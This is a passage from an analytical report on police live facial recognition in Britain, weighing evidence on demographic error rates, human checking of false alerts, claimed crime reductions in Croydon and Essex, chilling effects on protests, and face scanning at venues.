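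Jennings nevertheless summarises the Cambridge study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification. The force's summary is too reassuring, because the study described the imbalance as "unlikely to be due to chance alone", in a passage quoted by Wilding and Booth.

How police describe a gap also matters. Before buying Corsight's software, Essex relied partly on 2022 tests by NIST, which compared pairs of faces. An older version of the software wrongly matched Black women in 11 out of 10,000 comparisons and white women in five. Jennings reports the gap as "just 6 in 10,000", but the error rate for Black women was also more than twice the rate for white women.

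The academics writing in Policing Insight say that current British systems are no less accurate on non-white faces. That is a reasonable summary of how the software performs at strict thresholds, where hardly anyone triggers a false alert. But it isn't true at every threshold, and a force can quickly change the one it uses.

### When the system recognises one group better

The Cambridge researchers found that the Essex system was significantly better at recognising Black participants. According to Jennings, it would identify about ten more Black people than white people if 100 of each, all on the watchlist, walked past. The NPL found a gap in the same direction, with 94% of Black men and 86% of white men recognised, but it was not statistically significant.

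The pattern was different in Mansfield's test of the NEC software, where the system recognised Black women least often, at 83%, though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. A finding about the vans in Essex therefore can't be applied to those in London.

Some people will doubt that better recognition can be unfair. A man wanted by a court has no right to escape because the camera is poor at recognising him, and no innocent person suffers when police find him. Missing more suspects just to even out the numbers would help nobody.

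Two men wanted for the same offence might pass the same van. If one is Black and is more likely to be arrested because of how the software processes his face, the law is applied more heavily to him for a reason unrelated to what he did. Bland told Wilding and Booth that this "warrants further investigation". Even if neither man could complain about his own arrest, the difference in their treatment is unfair.

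The fairness of the gap also depends partly on whom police put on the watchlist and why. Being easier to recognise helps missing children, so those the system fails to recognise are worse off. But a registered offender who is easier to recognise faces more stops that find nothing, even while obeying every restriction.

The Cambridge team suggested lowering the threshold below 55. In the NPL's results for Corsight, this does narrow the gap in recognition. The system recognised Black men nearly eight percentage points more often than white men at 55, and less than five points more often at 40. But at 40, Black women triggered false alerts on a tenth of their walks, so police would be reducing inequality in the recognition of wanted people by increasing it in the treatment of innocent people.

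This conflict is less severe with a short watchlist. The NPL estimates that with 1,800 images and a threshold of 50, Black women would trigger a false alert about once in every 3,700 walks past the camera, well within the College of Policing's limit of one in 1,000. It judges the software equitable at that setting, but not with 18,000 images, because the rate for Black women would be ten times as high and would exceed the limit. Essex could therefore lower its threshold somewhat without much harm, but a force with lists as long as the Met's would have less room to do so.

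### Where police put the cameras

Garbett argues that the Met uses LFR disproportionately against Black and other minority ethnic people. Equal error rates across ethnic groups would not settle that complaint, because where the Met places its cameras also affects who is wrongly flagged.

Suppose the software wrongly flags one person in 10,000, whatever their race. Police scan 300,000 people in a district where 40% of passers-by are Black, and 100,000 in a district where 10% are. They should expect to wrongly flag 40 people, 13 of them Black. If they had used the same software to scan 200,000 people in each district, they should still expect to wrongly flag 40 people, but only ten of them would be Black.

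The Met would answer that it sends cameras to places with a lot of crime. That may justify each location, but residents of heavily scanned districts still bear more of the harm from mistakes. They also get more of any benefit, so whether the cameras do them more good than harm depends partly on whether LFR reduces crime there.

A watchlist made up largely of young Black men will also tend to produce false alerts on young Black men. Mansfield suggests that forces could test a particular watchlist for this before a deployment. Essex would struggle to do so because it does not routinely record the ethnicity of the people on its lists. The force says this is because it chooses people on crime data and intelligence alone. It has reviewed its past alerts, interventions and arrests and found no disparity, but it can't know who walked past unrecognised.

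### How well people catch the software's mistakes

Neither NPL test included an operator, so the error rates above describe the software alone. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection a human check can add.

In one study, 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces each saw 12 pairs of faces chosen using one of four commercial algorithms. Nine pairs showed different people whom the algorithm would wrongly match at some threshold, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers could take as long as they liked.

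People checking the matches caught more than 90% of the false ones at the loosest settings, but only about 80% at the strictest. Strict thresholds make the check harder because they filter out the easy cases and leave only people who look very alike, such as the pair in Essex on 26 August. A force that raises its threshold will have fewer false alerts, but its staff will fail to spot a larger share of them.

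The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the genuine matches. If operators performed the same way on the crowd of 100,000 at the higher recognition rate, false alerts would fall from 17 to about four and correct ones from 18 to about 12, so their caution would spare some innocent people a stop but let some wanted people go.

Trained police staff may do better than the volunteers, but the experiment was in some ways easier than their job. The volunteers saw sharp, well-lit photographs and weren't told that a computer had already matched the faces. An operator in a van always knows this, and has only seconds to decide before the person walks away.

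Results from real deployments are less encouraging, though the numbers are small. In the Met's early trials, staff rejected 16 of the 42 alerts and lost four people in the crowd, according to Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray's *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2*. Officers stopped the other 22 people, 14 of whom had been misidentified. If all 16 rejections were right, staff caught about half of the software's mistakes before they led to a stop. In 2025, by Rowley's account, officers dismissed four of eight misidentifications on sight.

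A face-to-face check should then catch any error the operator missed. The best-known case in which this did not happen quickly is Shaun Thompson's. Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people to prevent knife crime, was walking home from a volunteering shift in February 2024 when an LFR camera near London Bridge wrongly matched him with a man on the Met's watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked for his fingerprints and eventually let him go. By his account, they kept him there for almost half an hour and threatened to arrest him, even though he had shown them several identity documents.

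Thompson's stop was much worse than the minute or two Rowley describes, but it was not an arrest. In a case Wilding and Booth mention, police did arrest a man, after a retrospective search, for a burglary 100 miles away. Thompson challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026.

Thompson had his documents with him, so the officers could have corrected the mistake quickly. By his account, they instead treated the alert as a reason to doubt the documents. The Met counts one false alert whether an operator dismisses a bad match in the van or an officer detains the wrong man for half an hour.

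## Whether it reduces crime

LFR could help police find wanted people, save police time or lower crime without doing the other two. Police could use it to arrest hundreds of people they would have found the following week anyway. They could also use it to find people who would otherwise have stayed free for years, without any change in the number of street thefts. Supporters often claim all three benefits together. The London Assembly's July 2026 motion, for example, credits LFR with helping the Met both to identify wanted offenders and to prevent crime.

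To show that live facial recognition (LFR) helps find wanted people, a police force has to compare how long they stay free with and without it. To show that it saves time, the force has to compare the hours officers and staff spend on each arrest with the hours other methods take to find similar people. A reduction in crime is the hardest to prove, because researchers need similar places without LFR for comparison and have to check that crime hasn't just moved a few streets away.

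### Faces scanned per arrest

In the Croydon pilot, about 2,700 people walked past the cameras for each arrest. In Essex, the rate was about 21,600 faces per arrest before the force paused its deployments, based on totals given by Jennings, and has been about 6,200 since it resumed them, based on figures from Biometric Update.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | Arrests per deployment |
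|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 | 7.2 |
| Essex, August 2024 to August 2025 | 2,586,230 | 120 | 21,600 | 1.6 |
| Essex, April to July 2026 | 353,000 | 57 | 6,200 | 2.6 |

Much of the gap between London and Essex probably comes from the watchlists. The Met's lists contain roughly seven times as many people as recent ones in Essex, so more people in a London crowd can trigger a correct alert. A force could improve its ratio just by adding people wanted for minor offences, so the ratio is a poor measure of how useful the arrests are.

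The improvement within Essex is harder to explain. After the restart, the force scanned about half as many faces per deployment but got more alerts from them. It may have better software or be choosing better sites. It also raised the minimum face size that the system compares, so the system may be counting fewer passers-by.

Police in England and Wales scanned 13.3 million faces between 2015 and September 2025 and took enforcement action 2,655 times, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. That is about one action per 5,000 faces, but the actions include cautions and other measures as well as arrests.

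### What the arrests led to

The Metropolitan Police gave details of three people jailed after the Croydon cameras flagged them. A man who had breached the conditions of his electronic tag, in a case involving strangulation and assaults on emergency workers, got 18 months. A registered sex offender got six months for breaching his conditions, and a man who had failed to report to a police station under a court order got four months. The force did not say how many of the 173 arrests led to a charge or a conviction.

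Of those arrests, 37 were for breaching court-imposed conditions. In the first three months, about a third of the people arrested were suspected of offences against women and girls, according to HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK*. Others faced a return to prison or were suspected of burglary or carrying weapons.

Of the 119 stops that Essex Police lists on its website, 44 led to arrests. Another 49 ended in "other disposals", which the force doesn't define, and the remaining 26 apparently ended in neither. Jennings says the force analyses crime outcomes every quarter, so it could probably publish charges and convictions too.

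It is also unclear how many of the people arrested would have stayed free without LFR. One woman arrested in Croydon had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, and the cameras almost certainly brought her arrest forward. A man wanted for a rape in Croydon in November had been free for five months at most, and detectives might have been close to finding him. Arresting a rape suspect even a month earlier could prevent another attack, but it is a smaller achievement than finding someone who would otherwise never have been caught.

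Similarly, police arrested only seven of the 86 registered sex offenders they stopped at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival. Unlike home visits, LFR can show that an offender has gone to an event a court order bars him from. But the Home Office doesn't say whether there were fewer sexual offences at the carnival, and someone who breaks a registration rule isn't necessarily about to attack anyone.

### Officers' time and money

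Essex Police say LFR is faster than an officer trying to spot 1,000 wanted people in a crowd. Police rarely search that way, so it would be fairer to compare LFR with officers who visit a suspect's last address, call relatives or follow up a tip.

The Met's figure of one arrest every 35 minutes is based on how long the cameras were on rather than the hours staff worked. The Met did not say in its announcement how many officers and staff attended, but if there were ten, each arrest took nearly six hours of staff time, excluding the time spent preparing the watchlist and dealing with the suspect in custody.

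Essex Police uses about eight staff on each deployment, according to figures it released in May 2025. If each deployment took a full shift, the force used about five staff shifts per arrest in its first year and about three after the restart. That might still take less staff time than knocking on doors, but nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for other methods.

Essex Police had spent £598,200 on LFR equipment and software by then. That is about £3,400 for each of the 177 arrests up to July 2026. The true cost is higher because this leaves out wages, overtime and any later spending. The force doesn't record staff costs separately for LFR, so it can't easily tell whether the technology saves money.

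*Predicting Success of Live Facial Recognition Operational Deployments* (2024) assesses the use of police resources by the probability that a wanted person in the area will walk through the zone where the camera can recognise her. The researchers simulated how crowds move around a police van and its warning sign. Their approach might help police choose a better place to park the van, but it can't show whether the officers would achieve more by doing something else.

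### The fall in crime in Croydon

The Met reported that crime in the pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls fell by 21%. The Home Office repeated both figures when it announced its planned law in November 2026.

Neither the Met nor the Home Office gave a comparison area or figures for nearby streets, so it is impossible to tell whether crime moved there. The Met's announcement also omits the boundaries of "the area" and the number of offences. A 10.5% fall could be chance if it means 20 fewer crimes, but that is unlikely if it means 500. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted that the force provided no evidence directly linking the fall in offences against women and girls to facial recognition.

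Neighbourhood crime also fell across London, by 14% in the year to June (apparently June 2026), and thefts from the person fell by 23%, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London, after Met boosts local policing*. The force linked these falls to hundreds of extra officers patrolling hotspots. Neighbourhood crime is a narrower category than the total reported for Croydon, and police used LFR vans in other parts of London too, so the figures don't allow a proper comparison. But they make it quite plausible that crime in Croydon would have fallen without the new cameras.

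The Met chose Croydon, a crime hotspot, and crime in places picked after a bad period often falls anyway. Police had also used LFR there before. If they did so in the previous winter, the Met was comparing one period of LFR with another.

The cameras were also on for only about 2% of the six months. Even if nobody had committed a crime during that time, total crime would have fallen by about 2%, or somewhat more if police chose the busiest times. For LFR to have caused most of the 10.5% fall, its effect would have had to last after the cameras went off.

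Live facial recognition could have reduced crime in Croydon. Of the offences linked to the arrests, 61% took place there, so police probably took some local offenders off the streets for a while. Others may have stayed away because they couldn't tell when the cameras were on. Spectator Australia says the fall in crime probably reflects deterrence, since people commit fewer crimes when they expect to be caught.

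LFR raises the risk of being caught mainly for people who are already on the watchlist. A shoplifter whom police have never identified can walk past the camera without triggering an alert. Someone who knows he is wanted has a reason to avoid Croydon high street, but he can steal from shops somewhere else. LFR can still prevent some crime by helping police catch prolific thieves, who can't steal from shops while they are in prison. UnHerd (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that the Met's expansion of fixed cameras is unlikely to prevent any crime.

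The Met also reported a slightly larger fall in crime after three months (12%, according to HSToday) than after six (10.5%). If both halves had similar amounts of crime, the fall in the second three months must have been about 9%. The 21% figure needs particular caution because the Met describes it as the biggest reduction, and anyone who compares enough types of crime will probably find one that fell a lot by chance.

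### The Cambridge study in Essex

Bland and Verrey, the Cambridge researchers who tested the Essex system's accuracy, published *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* in March 2026. The report combines three studies from January to June 2025. According to Biometric Update, one examined whether the Essex deployments affect crime levels. Big Brother Watch says that study found "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after deployment.

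Big Brother Watch is probably right that the researchers didn't find a clear reduction in crime. The group opposes LFR, and its short comment leaves out the study's design, its margin of error and the researchers' own conclusion. But Essex Police, who would have had good reason to mention a clear reduction, also leave the crime study out of their summary of the research, even though that summary begins by describing LFR as a way to help prevent crime.

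It matters how large an effect the study could have detected. Suppose researchers compare 40 deployments with 40 similar periods without LFR, and expect ten crimes in each period if LFR has no effect. Each group would then have about 400 crimes. If LFR cuts crime by 10%, the LFR group would have about 360, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of 40, so the researchers would get a statistically significant result only about three times in ten. They would almost always detect a 30% fall.

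These numbers are invented, but Essex had carried out only 51 deployments by May 2025, so the real study may have had the same problem. If so, its result is good evidence against a large effect on crime but weak evidence against a modest one. The result also doesn't support Big Brother Watch's description of LFR as "ineffective" in general, because police can find wanted people without reducing the crime rate.

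No published controlled study seems to have shown that LFR lowers crime. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* describes a comparison of earlier police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice that found no clear evidence of benefits. The comparison covered ten Met trials and 69 by South Wales Police, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards*.

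### Evidence from security cameras and number-plate readers

Researchers know much more about ordinary security cameras than about live facial recognition. Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, reviews the evidence in *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (2026). The most recent analysis of many studies found that security cameras cut crime by about 13% compared with similar areas, but had no significant effect on violent crime. Crime fell by about 15% where staff watched the footage live, but did not change significantly where nobody watched it. Combining cameras with measures such as police patrols or better street lighting cut crime by about 34%.

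A 10.5% fall in Croydon would therefore not be extraordinary for a camera scheme with officers nearby. But ordinary security cameras usually run all day, unlike the ones in Croydon. The fall in offences against women and girls would be more surprising, because many of those offences are violent.

Number-plate readers are a closer parallel to LFR. Piza reports that in well-designed field experiments, patrols with the readers consistently deterred no more crime than ordinary patrols. In one large American force, detectives recorded using the readers in only 5–7% of eligible investigations, and the readers helped to solve about 19% of those cases. LFR might work differently, since a wanted person can avoid plate readers by not driving. Still, these results are a good reason to doubt that LFR deters crime until someone tests it.

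London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per person on record, and Rowley gave some of the credit to facial recognition (both retrospective searches and LFR), along with better detective work and action against organised crime, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Murders also fell in the United States, where Piza thinks surveillance technology probably played a minimal role.

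### A trial that would settle the question

The government plans to increase the number of LFR vans from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. If the government chose at random which town centres got the new vans first, researchers could compare crime there with crime in the town centres still waiting.

They would also need to separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) describes a study by Weisburd (2021) that tracked patrol cars in Dallas and found that a 10% reduction in police presence led to a 7% increase in crime. One group of town centres should therefore get LFR with extra officers, another the same number of extra officers for the same hours without LFR, and a third only its usual policing. If crime fell equally in the first two groups, the software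 would not have reduced crime, though it might still have led to more arrests.

The trial would have to be large. On the same simple assumptions as the Essex example, researchers would need about 1,500 expected crimes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall, and about 17,000 to detect a 3% fall. Crime varies between towns for many other reasons, so a real trial would need more crimes than this, probably from dozens of town centres over several months.

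Researchers should publish their choice of outcomes before a trial starts, so that nobody can later choose the type of crime with the best result. They should also count offences in the surrounding streets and in the weeks after each deployment. Recorded crime could be misleading, because extra officers may notice offences that would otherwise go unreported. It would be useful to check these figures against emergency calls and hospital treatment for assaults.

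A second experiment could show how many arrests would have happened anyway. Police would put a random half of the people wanted for lesser offences on the watchlist. Three months later, researchers would compare the share of each half that police had arrested by any method. With about 4,000 people in each half, they could probably detect a difference of three percentage points. No force should leave a rape suspect off the list for an experiment, so the results would apply only to less serious cases. But those cases matter a lot, since Garbett says the Met mainly uses LFR to arrest people for theft.

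Both experiments could also measure the effect on police time if forces recorded every hour that officers and staff spent on preparation, deployments and arrests.

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police said fixed cameras in the West End would help it to "continue cutting crime". It could test that claim by installing the cameras a few streets at a time, in random order, but only before they cover the whole district.

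## Whether it keeps people away from lawful gatherings

Police hope that LFR cameras will keep wanted people off the streets where they are used, but the cameras may also deter other people from lawful gatherings such as protests and religious services. This is called a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they expect someone to watch or identify them. Big Brother Watch (2026) predicted that LFR at protests would "put many people off expressing their views", but hardly anyone has tried to measure whether it does.

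### How cameras could deter people

A woman who expects cameras to identify her at a march, and expects to suffer for it, may decide not to go. She might instead go with her face covered or keep quiet while there. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, add that people may avoid particular friends, groups or meetings for fear of "guilt by association".

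Some people may stay away from a lawful gathering because they believe the cameras can identify everyone who passes, although the Metropolitan Police's system can't name a passer-by who is not on its watchlist. Fussey and Murray cite research showing that people tend to overestimate what police technology can do. Others may fear being misidentified. Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's cameras confused with his brother, told the High Court that he was afraid it would happen again.

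Even a slight fear could affect turnout at a protest. A person loses little by staying at home, because one absence makes almost no difference to a march of 20,000. If thousands of people reason the same way, the march is much smaller.

### Why it is hard to measure

Interviewing people at a march leaves out those who stayed away. Comparing crowd sizes doesn't help much either, as the Met's first use of LFR at a protest shows.

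On 16 May 2026 the Met used LFR near the Unite the Kingdom march, organised in the name of the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. It estimated attendance at about 60,000, according to Vibe 107.6's *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*. The Met did not use LFR at the previous rally, in September 2025, where it put the crowd at 110,000 to 150,000.

Turnout roughly halved, but the cameras were only one of many changes. There had been violence at the September rally. In May the Met deployed 4,000 officers, made the organisers responsible for what speakers said and promised a "zero-tolerance approach", according to the Metropolitan Police's *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*. Some of those who stayed away may also have been planning violence, which police would want to deter.

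Crowd estimates are too rough to show a smaller effect. The Met estimated that between 15,000 and 20,000 people attended a pro-Palestinian march the same day. If cameras had kept away 4% of that crowd, the loss would have been 600 to 800 people, far less than the estimate's 5,000-person range.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that a "subjective chill" did not entitle people to challenge an Army surveillance programme (Valeska, 2021, *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance*). Someone who stays away from a gathering out of fear may have no other injury to show a court.

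Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson brought the High Court case *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Carlo said that using LFR at protests risked deterring lawful assembly and expression. The judges accepted that she had experience of watching deployments, but found that she had taken the role of an advocate, and excluded or gave no weight to much of her evidence. In the court's summary, her evidence concerns a general risk rather than any particular event she avoided, so it is weak evidence of how often people stay away, even if she is right about the risk.

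The judges accepted that LFR can affect assembly rights, and relied partly on the Met's policy of considering chilling effects before each deployment. But there is so little data that officers mostly have to guess at that risk.

### What people say they would do

The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, found in a 2019 report that 38% of people aged 16 to 24 would stay away from events where police were using live facial recognition. Of the more than 1,000 Londoners the panel surveyed, about 57% found police use of facial recognition acceptable and half thought it would make them feel safer, while more than a third had privacy concerns, according to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019).

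In its 2025 survey, the Home Office asked respondents whether knowing that police were using LFR in a particular public area would affect their decision to enter it.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No effect | 67% |
| Would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there | 17% |
| Would avoid it completely | 4% |
| Would be more willing to enter | 8% |
| Unsure | 5% |

About one person in five was less willing to enter, but most of them would only consider changing their plans. The panel's figure is higher partly because it covers only young people, and the Home Office also found that young people were more likely to consider avoiding LFR. The questions also differed, since the panel asked about events and the Home Office asked about an area.

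These answers probably overstate how many people would avoid an ordinary street. Telling a researcher that you would take another route is easy, but taking it may make you late for work. The Home Office also told respondents that the cameras were there, while real passers-by can easily miss a sign.

For some protests, though, the national figures may understate how many people would stay away. People from ethnic minorities, men, graduates, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were all more likely than others to consider avoiding LFR. A march against racism or a Pride parade might draw heavily on these groups and so could lose a larger share of its crowd, particularly if people mind being recognised at a protest more than in a shopping street.

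Experiments have not filled this gap. *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, by David Karpa, describes how he and Michael Rochlitz told some American respondents in 2022 that a hypothetical government platform using facial recognition could identify people at an unauthorised protest. They then measured respondents' support for the platform, not their willingness to attend a protest.

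### What happened to people who avoided the cameras

Fussey and Murray watched six of the Met's trials between June 2018 and February 2019. They sat in control rooms, attended briefings and interviewed regulators and campaigners. They can't say how many people stayed away, because they did not survey them. Their report is more useful on whether someone could avoid the cameras without getting into trouble.

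In Romford, people could easily avoid the cameras by crossing the street. In Stratford, they had to take an 18-minute detour or pay to pass through the Underground station's ticket barriers. At one Soho deployment, people reached the signs only after the cameras had already captured them. Elsewhere, they had a few seconds to read and understand a sign and decide whether to avoid the cameras.

Police also changed how they interpreted people avoiding the cameras. At Stratford, commanders told officers that turning back was "not an indicator of suspicion", but also described it as a sign that LFR was disrupting crime. In Soho, they told officers to consider stopping people who avoided the cameras on purpose. By the Romford deployment, officers could check the identity of anyone whose avoidance they thought suspicious.

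Police arrested eight people on the first day in Romford, only two of them because of an LFR alert. Four of the others had hidden their faces or avoided the cameras. One of the four was wanted for a serious offence, and police arrested the other three for drug offences. The trial ended early because so many officers were busy with people who had refused to walk past the cameras.

Officers also stopped a man who had partly covered his face with a scarf. They photographed him, checked him against the watchlist and found no match. After an argument, they fined him £90 for a public order offence. Campaigners said police had goaded him, while police said he had become abusive.

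The arrests suggest that some people who avoided the cameras had something to hide. But if police treat avoidance as suspicious, an innocent person who doesn't want to be scanned may be better off staying at home than turning back at the sign.

These events are more than seven years old, and police practice may have changed. At the May 2026 protests, however, the Met gave officers the power to order people to remove face coverings. The power was part of a wider plan to prevent disorder, but it limited one way of attending without showing a face to a camera. A mask may not prevent identification anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* discusses tools for identifying masked protesters, citing Corsight, whose software Essex Police use. It adds that some disabled people need to wear a mask to take part.

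Interviews give some idea of how surveillance affects attendance. According to ASIS, a Brooklyn imam said that people told him they would pray at home because of the police camera outside the mosque. His account is second-hand and involved an ordinary camera, but it describes a change in behavior as well as feelings. Fussey and Murray quote research by Valerie Aston in which overt police surveillance made protest groups seem less legitimate and deterred people from taking part. But Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), who studied surveillance at Extinction Rebellion's protests in The Hague, say there is little research on how it affects activists.

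### Evidence from behaviour

The best evidence that surveillance changes lawful behaviour comes from studies of internet use. Jonathon Penney, whom Fussey and Murray cite, found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about American online surveillance. In a field experiment with a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that data surveillance caused people to censor themselves online. Both studies make a chilling effect from LFR more plausible, but neither shows how large it would be, because skipping an article is much easier than missing a march with friends.

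The closest study of facial recognition and protest is from China. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented in August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras and compared the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. It also recorded which cities had bought facial recognition.

Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests in a city. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places, but possibly more between 200 and 400 metres away, so people may have just moved a short distance.

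This is a correlation, and a city that buys facial recognition may also spend more on other ways of stopping protests. The researchers think that facial recognition mainly helps the authorities find organisers and intervene before a protest grows. If so, most of the fall in protests is not a chilling effect, because many people would have had no protest to join. British police can't prevent a lawful march by detaining its organisers, so the result is weak evidence about London.

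### Russia and Hungary

People have better reason to be afraid where the state punishes peaceful protesters. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel and identified him. A week later they arrested him in the metro, apparently after live cameras had located him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration with an object he could quickly put up and take down.

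In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin couldn't prove directly that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use. The judges accepted that police had used it, partly because there was no other explanation for how they found him so fast. The judges warned that using the technology against peaceful protesters could deter other people from protesting, but they did not need to estimate how many.

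In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned gatherings that broke the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children. The law let police use facial recognition to identify attendees, who faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Passed before Budapest Pride, it was a clear threat to the event, and its legality under the EU's AI Act was doubtful from the start.

Police banned the march, but the city's mayor backed it as a municipal event and it went ahead on 28 June. Organisers estimated the crowd at 100,000 to 200,000, several times the previous record of about 35,000. Police later said they would not take action against participants.

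The threat of identification clearly did not prevent a record turnout, and the ban probably attracted people who would not otherwise have gone. Some people may still have stayed at home, such as a teacher who had not told her employer she was gay, but their absence would be hard to detect in such a large crowd. The size of the crowd also made the threat less credible, since fining 100,000 people is much harder than fining one man with a cardboard figure. Loucaides argues in *An end to privacy* that facial recognition is ending protesters' safety in numbers. The turnout in Budapest suggests that numbers can still protect people, at least when the authorities don't want to punish a very large crowd. It would be easier to frighten people away from a small protest in a provincial town.

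Officials can also threaten people without passing a law. At protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, a police officer in a helicopter told the crowd over a loudspeaker that they were all on camera and said, "I'm going to come to your house", according to Biometric Update's *Police, federal video surveillance of anti-ICE protests in Los Angeles raise alarms*. Whether or not the police could have identified everyone, the threat may have made some people less willing to protest again.

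### Do notices, exclusions and deletion remove the fear?

Supporters of LFR can reply that police in London use it differently from police in Moscow. British police put up signs, have mostly kept LFR away from protests and delete the template of anyone who doesn't match. Someone who understood all this and trusted the police would have little reason to miss a march.

Notices let people avoid a scan, but if the cameras cover the way into a protest, avoiding them may mean missing it. Advance notice makes the choice fairer but may also lead more people to stay away.

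Jaffer's *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition* reports that, after the September 2025 rally, Rowley said the Met had never used LFR at a protest in London. Eight months later, the force used it in policing one. It kept the cameras away from the route, assembly points and rallies, but put them in a part of Camden where it expected marchers to pass. Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026) reports that they were at Euston and King's Cross stations. Keeping cameras off the route would make little difference to a marcher arriving there by train.

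The Met said it had intelligence of a threat to public safety. LFR led to three arrests that day, all of people wanted for failing to appear in court and none linked to either protest. The cameras may have discouraged someone dangerous from coming, but the arrests don't show that they did.

Deletion is the strongest part of the reply, because a peaceful marcher who was not on the watchlist would leave no template behind. But many people don't know this or don't believe it. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that 62% of Londoners in a 2026 Opinium poll were concerned about how images of faces would be stored. A company that sells "privacy-first" face verification commissioned the poll, so it had an interest in the result, and concerned people may still attend gatherings. Clearer information might reassure some of them, though probably not those who distrust the police.

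Deletion also doesn't cover ordinary video. Police can search footage of a march afterwards, and in May 2026 the Met was still trying to identify more than 50 suspects from the September rally, where it had not used LFR. A protester who fears recognition has some reason to worry even without a live system. This weakens the case against LFR in particular, since a ban on live use would remove only part of the fear.

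### Protests, shopping streets and football

The deterrent effect is probably strongest at protests. Marching reveals a political opinion, and the people running the cameras may be the ones the marchers are protesting against. Yet 64% of respondents to the Home Office survey accepted LFR at protests, more than the 55% who accepted it at festivals and carnivals. Graduates and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were less likely to accept it at protests. Many of those who accepted it may never go to a protest, so their approval doesn't show how people who do protest would react.

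Shoppers reveal much less about themselves by walking down a high street than people do by attending a gathering, and they can often shop elsewhere. Someone visiting a clinic or a mosque on that street has more to lose, and only 38% of respondents accepted LFR around places of worship. A shopping street would still be a good place to measure whether LFR keeps people away. Many town centres already count pedestrians automatically, so researchers could compare days with LFR to similar days without it, as long as they also counted people on the side streets. Police counts of scanned faces would not be enough, because they leave out people who avoided the cameras.

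People may also stay away because of the gathering itself. The Met says many Jewish and Muslim Londoners avoid central London on the days of certain marches because they are afraid of the people attending. If LFR made them feel safer, it could bring some people into the city centre while keeping others away, and a count of the whole area might show no change.

Football supporters probably have the least reason to stay away. A club often knows who bought a ticket, fans are used to cameras, and someone who has paid for a seat is unlikely to waste it. In the Home Office survey, 68% accepted LFR at large sporting events. But nobody seems to have measured whether LFR affects attendance, and supporters planning a protest against the club's owners might feel differently about the cameras.

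## Whether stadiums and other venues may scan their visitors

Venues scan visitors' faces to check tickets, to find people banned for violence or other misconduct, and sometimes to keep out people the owner dislikes. A single camera at a turnstile could serve all three purposes, but the alternatives to scanning differ for each, so a law that suits ticket checks may work poorly for ban lists.

| Use | Whose faces the venue needs to scan | Owner's case | Main objection |
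|---|---|---|---|
| Face tickets | Fans who have enrolled | Faster entry and less ticket touting | A phone ticket also works |
| Ban list | Everyone who enters | A banned fan can borrow a ticket but not a face | Thousands of people are scanned to find a few |
| Personal exclusions | Everyone who enters | Owners may choose their guests | The owner can punish lawful behaviour |

### What owners gain from each use

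A face ticket lets an enrolled fan show her face at the gate instead of her phone. The Partnership for New York City, a group of business leaders, argues in *Int. 213-2025, Prohibiting the Use of Biometric Identifiers* (2026) that this speeds up security checks at busy venues and that customers make an informed choice to use it. Face tickets can also make touting harder, because nobody else can use a ticket tied to the buyer's face.

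The business group also says that biometrics are much harder to steal than passwords. But Shahana Hanif, a New York City councillor who wants to ban the technology in businesses, told a March 2026 hearing that "you cannot cancel your face", according to Biometric Update's *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance*.

Face ticketing described as "verification" can also involve a search. If a fan presents only her face, the software has no name to check, so it may have to compare her face with those of everyone enrolled for that event. This matters less than a police search because the people on the list signed up to be on it.

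The owner's case is stronger for ban lists. A man banned for fighting can get in with a friend's ticket, and a steward can't memorise hundreds of faces. False alerts should also be rare, because a club's list is short. At the rate the National Physical Laboratory measured for Corsight's software, a list of 100 people would produce about one false alert per million visitors, or roughly one every 50 matches for a club with crowds of 20,000.

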